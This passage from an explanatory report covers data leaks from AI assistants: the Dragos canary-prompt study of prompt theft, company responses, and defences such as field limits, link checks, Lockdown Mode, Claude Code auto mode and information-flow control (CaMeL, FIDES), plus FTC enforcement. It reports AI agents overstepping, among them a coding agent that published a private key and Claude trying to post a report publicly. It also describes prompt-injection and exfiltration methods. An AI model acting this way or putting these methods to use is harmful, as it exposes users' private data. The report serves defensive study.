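The configuration is good evidence that the companies intended to forward data, since they had little reason to set up the forwarding and not use it. It doesn't prove which data arrived, because a server can remove fields before forwarding an event or add information from the user's account. The likely consequences also differ between Grok and Claude, because only Grok's ordinary conversations were open by default to anyone with the address.

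Rejecting cookies stopped the browser from sending these events. But a provider already has its customers' email addresses and conversations, and it can forward them without going through the browser. GoodRx uploaded its customer lists this way. The absence of tracking data from the browser is therefore weaker evidence against server-side forwarding than against an ordinary tracker.

Sometimes a recipient discloses what it received. Meta lets Facebook and Instagram users see a list of businesses that have shared information about their activity, including information sent between servers. A tester could use Claude or Grok with the same email address as their Facebook or Instagram account, then check this list. Finding the assistant's provider there would confirm the sharing, but its absence would prove little because Meta doesn't list everything it receives.

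### Two million prompts with planted secrets

An outsider usually can't ask a recipient what it did with the data, and the recipient may not know that an intruder has copied it. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore of the industrial security company Dragos described a way for outsiders to detect some of this use and copying.

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained canaries that appeared in no other prompt. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists four kinds of canary: web links, passwords, references to private code repositories, and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts whose activity Dragos recorded.

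In the tests of mental health apps, a canary was a phrase that researchers searched for in captured traffic. Moore's canaries could reveal a leak without captured traffic, because anyone who used one contacted a system that Dragos was watching. For example, if a link appears in one prompt, sent to one provider on August 3, and a computer opens it on August 27, Dragos knows that a person or program has read the link and can look up the prompt, provider, model and privacy setting.

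Many of the prompts passed through several companies. A router such as OpenRouter forwards a request to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others, and that provider may forward it again. To trace these routes, the researchers included the address of an image on their own server and recorded which systems fetched it. They also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own, so the combined message revealed the chain. Several hundred of about 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

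Dragos's canaries showed that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. They also got keys from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests they were copying traffic as it arrived. If so, deleting prompts after processing, as the provider promised to do, could not have protected the keys.

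Some of the requests stolen at the other two providers carried the Zero Data Retention setting. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

Other people read the prompts without breaking in. One marketplace for AI services sends requests to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers offered models cheaply and logged the prompts they received. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one person in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. A separate router had been quietly sending some of its customers' traffic to the same marketplace, so sellers there could have logged prompts from people who had never chosen to use it. The router's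 operator told Dragos that it had stopped doing this.

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had opened links from over half of the test prompts that its models received from July to October. It opened links even from roughly two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. It also opened links from prompts that the researchers sent through American companies offering its models. Dragos's report did not name the lab, but Reuters later reported that it was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

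One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had another source. That person may have read a stored copy of the full prompt, as The Hacker News concludes, but a stored list of links would also have been enough, and MiniMax later said that its monitor had kept one.

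### How the companies responded

On November 22, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter says it withdrew some of the labels only as a precaution. It also notified potentially affected customers and began adapting Dragos's tests to run continually. OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

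Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named its three providers, and KBY Technologies points out that neither has said whether they are the same three. But several companies published their own accounts. Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026) lists three:

| Company | How it says the prompts got out | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a key to a private store of prompt samples | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
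| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | Novita gave no dates |

Together had collected the prompt samples for software testing. Its automated scan found the published key, but an intruder had already used the key to download the samples and search them for passwords and other keys. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), five of the credentials the intruder tried were Dragos's canaries. Together says it has no reason to think the intruder passed the samples on, and understands that they have since been deleted. It has made Zero Data Retention the default for new accounts and now checks proposed code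 changes for credentials.

MiniMax said on November 24 that it had turned off its link monitor on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. Apart from the opening of the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had received prompts or replies. The News International notes that MiniMax did not comment on the link in the workplace chat or on later attempts to download code mentioned in the prompts. Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secrets they had sent to three of the models as exposed.

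Dragos sells security products, so it benefits from reports like this. But the companies' statements support important parts of its account. Together's statement is particularly strong evidence because it links Dragos's canaries to a theft that Together itself confirmed.

### What a canary can prove

An AWS key is too long and random to guess. If a person or program uses a key that Dragos put in only one prompt, the key almost certainly came from a copy of that prompt or from someone who had a copy. The leak must have happened between the prompt and the key's first use.

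The use of a canary doesn't always reveal which company leaked it. If a prompt passed through a router, a reseller and an inference provider, any of them could have leaked it. Dragos could narrow down the source by comparing routes. Systems fetched links from prompts for MiniMax's models even when different companies had relayed the prompts, which pointed to the lab rather than to any one reseller.

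An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because software may open links for ordinary reasons, such as when an assistant with web search needs to read a page mentioned in the prompt. But one large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single search request, which is hard to explain as part of answering that request.

An unused canary is even weaker evidence. Somebody may have copied the prompt but not yet looked at it, recognised the key as bait, or wanted only the rest of the text. If each stolen canary has a 1% chance of being used, the chance that a thief could take 200 prompts without setting off an alarm is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A thief with no interest in keys or links would never set one off, however many prompts the researchers send.

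Misuse of health data is harder to detect than misuse of stolen AWS keys. Thieves try the keys because access to a cloud account is valuable, and each attempt leaves a record. Someone who reads that a user has gestational diabetes can save the fact, sell it or use it to choose an advertisement without contacting any system that a researcher controls. A researcher could put a canary link, which records when someone opens it, beside the diagnosis in an invented medical record, but would learn nothing if a model summarised the record and left out the link.

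## Limiting what an assistant can send

An assistant that has passed many privacy tests could still put a diagnosis in its next request. Developers can deal with this by restricting the software that carries the request. If a booking tool has fields only for a date, a time and a number of guests, the model can't use it to send the restaurant a sentence about diabetes. This restriction is a guarantee because it holds whatever the model writes, whereas telling the model to protect privacy only makes leaks rarer.

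Each guarantee covers only some of the routes by which data leaves, and the stronger ones usually make the assistant less useful.

### Keeping conversations away from trackers

The easiest restrictions to adopt apply to the chat page. If a provider removes a tracker from that page, the tracker can no longer leak data from later conversations. The provider loses some information about how people use the service, but it can keep the tracker on its other pages.

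Jazlan and colleagues recommend keeping session replay off the pages where logged-in users chat. If a provider uses it there anyway, they recommend masking questions, replies and account details. Masking is a weaker measure because it protects only the parts of the page that the developers have marked, so a redesign could expose new, unmarked parts.

A provider can keep prompts out of page titles and addresses with little downside, although a user with several chats open would find it harder to tell her browser tabs apart. The provider can also remove the conversation's identifier from the address it reports to a tracker. The tracker can then record that someone opened a chat, but not which one. For other tools, the provider only needs to change the settings. Character.AI sent users' email addresses to Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and set it to record their IP addresses. Jazlan and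 colleagues consider both unnecessary for typical error monitoring.

None of these fixes affects tool calls, which usually leave from the provider's servers.

### Giving the model less

An assistant's software could load medical records only when the user opens a health chat, or fetch one blood-test result instead of the whole file. The model can't copy facts that never enter its context, though it might still guess some of them from the rest of the conversation. If another model chooses which records are relevant, it can choose wrongly, so withholding records then makes leaks less frequent but doesn't rule them out.

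Limiting what an assistant can send makes it less helpful. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff only until July 2026, when it stopped separating health records from other chats.

Another option is to keep the private documents on the user's own computer. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a small local model that reads the documents and works with a larger model in the cloud. Nothing from the documents reaches the cloud model except what appears in the answer. To check this, the researchers planted a secret code in the documents and ran 48 sessions with each method. Uploading the documents exposed the code every time, while the answer-only design never sent it to the cloud outside the answer.

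By itself, a result of zero in 48 would be consistent with a leak rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also proved that the design can't leak this way, so the test mainly checked the software. They also tested a design in which the local model sent drafts to the cloud. The code never appeared in that design's final answers, but it reached the cloud through the drafts in 5 of 48 sessions designed to extract it.

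### Counting what a field can carry

Sometimes the model needs the diagnosis, for example to suggest a suitable restaurant. The developer of the booking plug-in can then limit what the model can pass on. A field's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it accepts. In a text field that allows 64 symbols, each character carries up to six bits, because 2⁶ is 64, so 200 characters carry up to 1,200 bits.

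| Field in the booking form | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, 200 characters of free text | 64²⁰⁰ | 1,200 bits |
| Date, within the next 64 days | 64 | 6 bits |
| Time, from a list of 16 | 16 | 4 bits |
| Dietary need, from a list of 16 | 16 | 4 bits |
| Number of guests, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 3 bits |

Without the notes, the form can carry at most 17 bits per booking. This limit holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, as long as the software rejects any value not on the lists.

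The software also has to limit the number of calls, because a thousand choices from the dietary list could carry 4,000 bits, more than three full notes fields. Even a few calls can be enough to send a short secret. An NHS number has nine free digits, or about 30 bits, and an attacker who controlled the model could send it in eight choices from a list of 16. The choice of restaurant also carries information if the same company can see bookings at many restaurants.

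*Answer-Only Disclosure* applies a similar limit to answers. Its software keeps a ledger of how much private information each answer may reveal. Without a budget, answers revealed the planted code in 46 of the 48 sessions designed to extract it. With a budget of 16 nats (about 23 bits), none did. But the code had a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so the budget was large enough to let it through. *Answer-Only Disclosure* therefore reports this result as an observation, not a guarantee.

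A capacity limit works well against someone trying to copy a whole medical record, but it does much less to protect a fact such as a pregnancy, which takes one bit to reveal. If one of the 16 dietary options is "pregnancy-safe menu", the restaurant learns about the pregnancy from a single choice. The developer therefore has to consider what each option reveals as well as how many there are. Fixed lists are also less convenient for users, since someone with an unusual allergy may have to phone the restaurant.

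### Restricting where data can go

With a destination allowlist, the software can contact only the addresses on a list. This stops an attacker's website from receiving anything directly, whatever the model writes. It doesn't limit what the model sends to the sites on the list, which has to include the restaurant.

In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed list is either insecure or too restrictive. Fetching a page from a public website is normally harmless, but the same request leaks data if the model has put something confidential in the address. A list that permits or blocks the whole website must allow both requests or prevent both.

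Allowlists also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to approved files and network connections, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability has to be configured. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, lets developers list the domains it may contact and choose which kinds of web request it may make. Even if it may only fetch pages, data can still be sent out in the web addresses it requests.

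OpenAI checks whole addresses instead of relying on a list of trusted sites. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. OpenAI compares each address with an index of public web pages, built without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address is already in the index, it is unlikely to contain a secret from the user's chat, so ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise, the assistant tries another site or the user sees a warning.

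An earlier version of the check was less reliable. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI introduced it in December 2023, but a security researcher found ways around it, and it was missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

Even with a perfect index, an assistant can still leak some data, because the model chooses which public page to open. An attacker could publish 64 pages, one for each symbol, and wait for the index to include them. If injected text made the assistant open them in an order that spelled out a message, 200 visits would send as much as the 200-character notes field. The index check alone would not stop this, though other safeguards might detect the pattern.

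OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services, and prevents apps from making changes there, when either would conflict with its protections.

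Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because it doesn't depend on an AI system that a clever attack could fool. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attackers.

The guarantee covers only what the mode turns off. OpenAI warns on its *Lockdown Mode* help page that data could still leak through apps that remain enabled or through new techniques. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, ChatGPT's memory or the use of conversations for training. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps stay on. OpenAI advises them not to let even a trusted app make changes unless they're sure an attacker won't see the result. For example, an attacker might see changes to a shared calendar, even if its owner trusts the calendar company.

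### Asking the user first

When software can't determine whether a transmission is acceptable, it can ask the user. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which checks for requests that would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the request. The safeguard can be useful even when there is no attacker. In an example from OpenAI, a link to a car search also reveals to the search company that the user lives in London, which she may be happy to share.

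Asking users for confirmation works only if they read what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

An experiment that Anthropic paid for is better evidence. In it, 1,053 professional testers used a coding assistant, and one permission request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People might also be more careful with a message that shows their own diagnosis than with a command that is dangerous in general.

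People seem to look more closely at some kinds of request than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but one question about a whole task probably gets more attention than the fiftieth question about a command.

Anthropic responded by having a model review most actions. Its auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. The reviewing model checks whether code is going to a public or a private place. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. That attempt was much like the leaks of screenshots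 through GitHub.

In auto mode, the reviewing model is supposed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside. This works only if the model recognises what the action does. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the system with synthetic examples, the model missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk. It has a commercial interest in showing that auto mode beats human approval, but the measured gap between the two is large.

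| Control | What makes the decision | Does it hold whatever the model writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices in a plug-in's fields | A list of permitted values | Yes, up to the field's capacity |
| Destination allowlist | A list of addresses | Yes for the address, no for the contents |
| OpenAI's link check | An index of public pages | Yes for new text in the address, no for the choice of page |
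| Lockdown Mode | A setting that turns features off | Yes, for those features |
| Confirmation | The user | No |
| Auto mode | A second model | No |

### Following a diagnosis with labels

An allowlist doesn't check what a message contains, and people and models make mistakes when they judge the contents. Information-flow control avoids both problems by tracking where the data came from. The software labels data, passes the labels on as the assistant uses the data, and checks them before anything is sent. Information-flow control uses these labels to block leaks, while taint tracking on phones used similar labels mainly to detect them.

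Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a table for two on Friday at seven and to check her medical record for anything she should avoid eating. The record contains a diagnosis of gestational diabetes.

The software first labels the record as readable only by the user and her clinic. It labels her own request as readable by anyone. A rule lets the booking plug-in receive only data that the restaurant is allowed to read.

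When the assistant combines data, the label on the result lists only the readers that the sources' labels share. If the model reads the record, which only the user and her clinic may see, and then a letter that only the user and her insurer may see, only the user may read what it writes from the two. In set notation, {user, clinic} ∩ {user, insurer} = {user}.

Before sending the booking, the software checks the label on each field against the recipient. If the model has already read the record, the software can't determine which of the model's words depend on the diagnosis, so it applies the record's label to all of them and blocks even "two people, Friday at seven".

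One solution is to hide the record from the model that plans the task. The software stores the record under a name such as "record_1" and shows the model only that name. The model can then write the date and time without seeing the diagnosis. If it puts "record_1" in the notes field, the software looks up the label on the stored record and blocks the request.

To find out what the user should avoid eating, the planning model can have a second, quarantined model read the record. The quarantined model has no access to tools, and the software stores its answer under another name with the same label as the record. Sending the answer to the restaurant requires an exception, either from the user or from a rule that permits certain short answers.

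| What the booking request contains | Who may read it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time, from a model that hasn't seen the record | Anyone | Sent |
| Date and time, from a model that has read the record | User and clinic | Blocked |
| The stored record, inserted by name | User and clinic | Blocked |
| "Low-sugar menu", from the quarantined model | User and clinic | Blocked unless the user or a rule allows it |

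A second kind of label records whether an outsider could have written the data. A restaurant's reviews would be untrusted, for example, because one of them might contain a prompt injection telling the assistant to include the user's medical history. Once the planning model has read untrusted text, the software can block any action with serious consequences.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two influential systems of this kind, both published in 2025, build on Simon Willison's earlier idea of separating a model that plans from one that reads untrusted data.

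In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before it sees any data. Text in a web page or medical record can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe this guarantee as control-flow integrity. If the program has no instruction to send an email, an injected command to email the record to an attacker has no effect.

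This guarantee doesn't keep the diagnosis out of the booking. Even without an attacker, the planning model could write a program that copies the diagnosis from the record into the notes field. CaMeL can prevent this with policies that restrict who may receive each value, but *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that it doesn't check data flows without them. Developers write a policy for each tool, so, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*, the protection also depends on their getting every policy right.

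Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), plans one step at a time and hides data under names, as in the booking example. The planning model can read hidden data, but if it does, its later actions carry the stricter label. Labels can also reflect how much information a value can hold. An answer limited to yes or no gets a different label from free text, so a developer can allow the yes-or-no answer through and still block free text.

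Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving email, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Attackers' instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. The test measured resistance to attackers, and FIDES hid only untrusted data during it. The design also allows FIDES to hide a trusted medical record, but the researchers did not test this.

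The choice of policy matters a great deal for health data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same policies as Costa and colleagues. Under these policies, a tool may send data out if the recipient is a permitted reader or if the decision to send came from a trusted context. The second condition assumes that if no attacker could have influenced the request, the user meant to share the data.

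That is a poor assumption for an assistant with medical records, since agents often overshare even when nobody is attacking them. If the clinic's record counts as trusted, such a policy would let the model send the diagnosis to the restaurant. To prevent ordinary oversharing, a developer has to enforce the rule about who may read the data every time, which will block more requests or send more of them to the user for approval.

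### What newer systems gain and lose

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES in which the planning model is given the policies and can look for a way to finish the task without breaking them. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a source once. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email instead of ten separate actions. Prudentia has no blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

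SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, checks the entire plan before any tool runs. Stored results keep their labels in later conversations, which would be useful for an assistant's memory. SPA also checks decisions that depend on private data. Suppose a plan books an ordinary restaurant for most users and one that specialises in low-sugar food for users with diabetes. The booking contains no text copied from the user's private data, but the restaurant could still infer the diagnosis. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, and Costa and colleagues call its guarantee explicit secrecy because it covers only direct flows.

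Kim and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, extended labels to the shell, the text interface through which agents run other programs. Nobody can reliably predict everything a command will do, so their system, Flowsh, tracks which files the command reads and checks its network requests as they happen. Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command has finished, and it blocks network requests that break the policy unless the user has approved the destination.

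Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. The first agent may include untrusted text in its instructions, and the second then treats that text as a command from its user. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. Attackers can't add steps to the plan, but they can show a fake cookie notice that makes the agent follow the branch written for real ones.

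| System | Successful attacks in testing | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | None | Completed 41–59%, depending on the type of task, compared with 70–99% for an unprotected agent |
| Prudentia, with o3-mini | None | Completed 59% with no approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES |
| SPA | None on single requests, 0.2% on series of linked requests | Completed 29% of single requests, compared with 53% without label checks |
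| Flowsh | None | Completed 8–10 percentage points fewer than with a permissive sandbox, with 6–23 times fewer approvals per task |
| CaMeL, with several agents | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% unprotected | Completed 21.6 points fewer on average |
| Multi-CaMeL | None | Completed a further 3.2 points fewer |
| CaMeL for computer use | Injected steps impossible by design, fake screen content still a risk | Kept up to 57% of leading models' performance |

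These tests used different tasks and models, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. The results for FIDES and Prudentia come from models that were already old by late 2026, and the losses may be smaller now. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the two strongest models they tested lost 13.4 points with CaMeL, compared with 21.6 across all five.

Better models won't remove all of SPA's loss. Girrens and Wang attribute most of it to legitimate tasks that require the agent to act on outside information, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. Real and forged invoices carry the same label, so the software blocks both.

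The number of approvals a system still needs also matters, because fewer requests should make the harmful ones easier to notice. When Kolluri and colleagues ran Prudentia with the model o4-mini, it needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks. They assumed that a person would refuse any harmful request, but Anthropic's testers mostly approved one, so a system that relies on approval for its hardest cases may be less secure in practice than its proof suggests.

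Some researchers want more precise labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes recording how much information an output carries about the private data, which would combine labels with capacity limits. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds a separate model that compares an outgoing message with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated. This check could let through a booking that simple labels would block, but it makes the final decision depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

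### Where the guarantees stop

The strictest standard in this field is noninterference. An assistant would meet it if an outside observer could not tell apart two users who differed only in a secret, such as a pregnancy. Because a model's wording varies at random, applying the standard requires comparing the probabilities of what the assistant sends for each user.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves mathematically that a version of noninterference holds for agents, though an observer might still learn something from whether a task finishes. *PACE* (2026), which checks outgoing tool calls, uses noninterference as its standard and acknowledges that it doesn't fully meet it. Costa and colleagues consider the full standard too restrictive in practice, because an agent could contact hardly anyone after reading anything private.

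Labels on tool calls also miss some of the routes by which data reaches third parties. FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless, which makes sense when only the user sees it, but on a chat page with session replay the reply also goes to another company. A provider that adopts information-flow control therefore still has to stop its web pages from leaking data.

Data on the provider's own servers needs a different kind of protection. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute run AI models on servers that must prove cryptographically what software they are running before a user's device sends them data. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. These measures make it much harder for the provider to secretly copy or forward data, but only on servers with the full protection. At Phala, the attacker who read users' prompts had taken over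 a server without it. A protected server also doesn't limit what an assistant deliberately sends to a plug-in.

The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the tools are trustworthy. A pharmacy that is allowed to receive the name of the user's medicine could later sell that information to an advertiser without the assistant breaking any of its rules. The assistant's software can't control what the pharmacy does with the information, so the user has to rely on the pharmacy's promises, its contract with the provider and the law.

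## Comparing practice with promises, and what enforcement followed

The last step of an audit is to compare the captured traffic with what the company told its users in its privacy policy, consent banner and app-store label. In the United States, a mismatch can be illegal even if no law forbids the transfer itself. Regulators and a jury have acted on such evidence about health apps, but courts have barely begun to consider trackers on AI assistants.

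### Matching transmissions to promises

The auditor notes the data and the recipient in each transmission, then looks for a statement in the policy that covers both. She saves a copy of the policy at the time of the test, since the company may change it later. Suppose a chat service sends conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, the session-replay service. Its policy could deal with this in four ways:

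| Wording of the policy | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| "Microsoft Clarity records the text of your chats so that we can study how people use our pages" | Disclosed |
| "We may share content you submit with business partners" | Vague |
| A list of six recipients that leaves out Microsoft | Omitted |
| "We never share your chats with other companies" | Contradicted |

A contradiction between a company's promises and its practice is the easiest to use in court, because the company told its users something false. If the wording is vague, the company can argue in its defence that users agreed to the transfer. Even a clear disclosure doesn't settle whether the transfer is a leak.

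An auditor can test the promise in a consent banner by rejecting cookies and checking which trackers keep running. LeakyLM reports that in the IMDEA team's first tests, free ChatGPT accounts sent conversation titles to Google Analytics whether the user accepted or rejected cookies.

### What 20 chat services told their users

Jazlan and colleagues compared the traffic from the 20 chat services with the services' privacy policies, mostly using copies of the policies archived in the month of the tests. All 20 companies disclosed that they might use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support. But eight described only the kinds of recipients or the reasons for sharing, and named none of the third parties the researchers had observed.

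ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Clarity, which had received readable conversation text from all three. A partial list may mislead users more than no list, because they could reasonably assume it is complete. Anthropic and OpenRouter listed many of the third parties on their websites and described the data each type received.

LeakyLM is more critical of Anthropic. It found that none of the policies for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity clearly told users that advertising and tracking services receive data from their conversations. The two assessments are compatible, because a company can list its trackers without explaining that a page title or address may come from a private conversation.

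The notices users see when they open a private chat are mostly about retention, training and personalisation. Jazlan and colleagues found less tracking in private chats, but users could not have learned this from the notices.

### How accurate app-store labels are

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and Google added a similar "Data safety" section to Google Play in 2022. Both briefly summarize what data an app collects and why. Developers fill in this information themselves, and neither company checks every answer against the app's traffic.

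*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps. About a fifth were labelled as collecting no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a known tracking domain when the researchers first opened them. Some of these labels may still have been accurate, since Apple lets developers leave out certain kinds of optional collection, but it is unlikely that most were.

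In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80%. Mozilla did not capture traffic, so it couldn't tell whether the label or the policy was wrong. Neither study focused on health apps.

Labels are even less informative about an assistant. Google doesn't require developers to declare data as "shared" if it goes to a company that processes it on their behalf, or if the user specifically started the transfer. An assistant's label could therefore be accurate and still omit the diagnosis that a model sends to a pharmacy plug-in.

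### Why HIPAA leaves out most consumer apps

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US medical-privacy law, applies only to health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical bills, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and the companies that handle patient data on their behalf. Many Americans wrongly assume that it protects any information about their health.

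HIPAA applies to a hospital that records a woman's pregnancy, but usually not to a period tracker she downloads, because the app's developer is neither her doctor nor working for her doctor. If she asks the hospital to send her records to an app of her choice, HIPAA doesn't cover the app's copy. The same is true when a user connects hospital records to a consumer assistant such as ChatGPT, but an assistant that a hospital provides to its own patients would generally be covered.

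In August 2026 a Senate committee approved the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would create rules similar to HIPAA's for data from health apps and wearable devices. The bill now goes to the full Senate (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*). Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (2026) explains that the committee removed a duty on health apps to tell users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data. The committee's version would also require the health department to write rules on the minimum information needed to train or operate an AI model. Depending on how the department writes them, the rules might limit which records an assistant can load to book a restaurant.

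### The FTC's cases against four health companies

Without a general privacy law, the FTC has relied mostly on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

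| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | Legal ground | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo, 2021 | Sent period and pregnancy events to Facebook, Google and others after promising to keep health data private | Deception | No payment. Flo had to get consent before sharing health data, notify users and tell recipients to destroy the data |
| GoodRx, 2023 | Sent data about medicines and health conditions to advertising companies | Deception, unfairness and failure to report a breach | $1.5 million penalty and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
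| BetterHelp, 2023 | Gave Facebook, Snapchat and others email addresses and other data showing that people had sought therapy | Deception and unfairness | $7.8 million for refunds and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
| Premom, 2023 | Sent fertility data to Google and AppsFlyer, and identifiers and locations to two Chinese companies | Deception, unfairness and failure to report a breach | $100,000 federal penalty, $100,000 to two states and Washington, DC, and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |

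All four companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. GoodRx said it had dealt with the problem almost three years earlier, and BetterHelp described its practices as industry standard. The payments were small for companies of their size, but the advertising bans limited what they could do with their users' data.

Outside testing prompted much of this enforcement. The *Wall Street Journal* had captured Flo's traffic, *Consumer Reports* had examined GoodRx, and a watchdog group, the International Digital Accountability Council, had reported Premom to the FTC. But no outsider could have captured the customer lists that GoodRx uploaded from its own servers. The FTC could investigate those transfers because it can compel a company to hand over documents. Cases about an assistant's tool calls would probably depend on the same power.

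The FTC was still bringing such cases in late 2026. Scaturro and Zenda (2026) report in *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* that the agency barred a data company from selling phone data collected when people visited hospitals, dialysis clinics or abortion clinics. They note that little stops other companies from selling such data, although some states have passed their own rules. Washington State's law requires consent for sharing health data beyond what a service needs, and lets people sue.

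### When sharing counts as a breach

The FTC used the Health Breach Notification Rule to charge GoodRx and Premom with failing to report a breach. It issued the rule in 2009 for companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. For years the rule was widely read as being about hackers, and the FTC first enforced it in its case against GoodRx.

An amended version of the rule took effect in July 2024. It makes clear that the rule covers health apps, and that a breach includes a company's own disclosure of data without the user's authorisation. The company must notify each affected person and, where it can, name the third parties that received the data. If a breach affects 500 people or more, the company must notify the FTC at the same time, within 60 days of discovering it. Two of the five commissioners voted against the amendments, arguing that they went further than Congress had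 allowed.

The rule defines a personal health record as an electronic record that can draw information from several sources and is managed mainly for the individual. An assistant connected to both a hospital and Apple Health seems to fit. If so, its provider might have to notify a user when the model sends her diagnosis to a calendar company without her authorisation. This duty would apply even if nobody intended the disclosure.

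### The jury verdict against Meta

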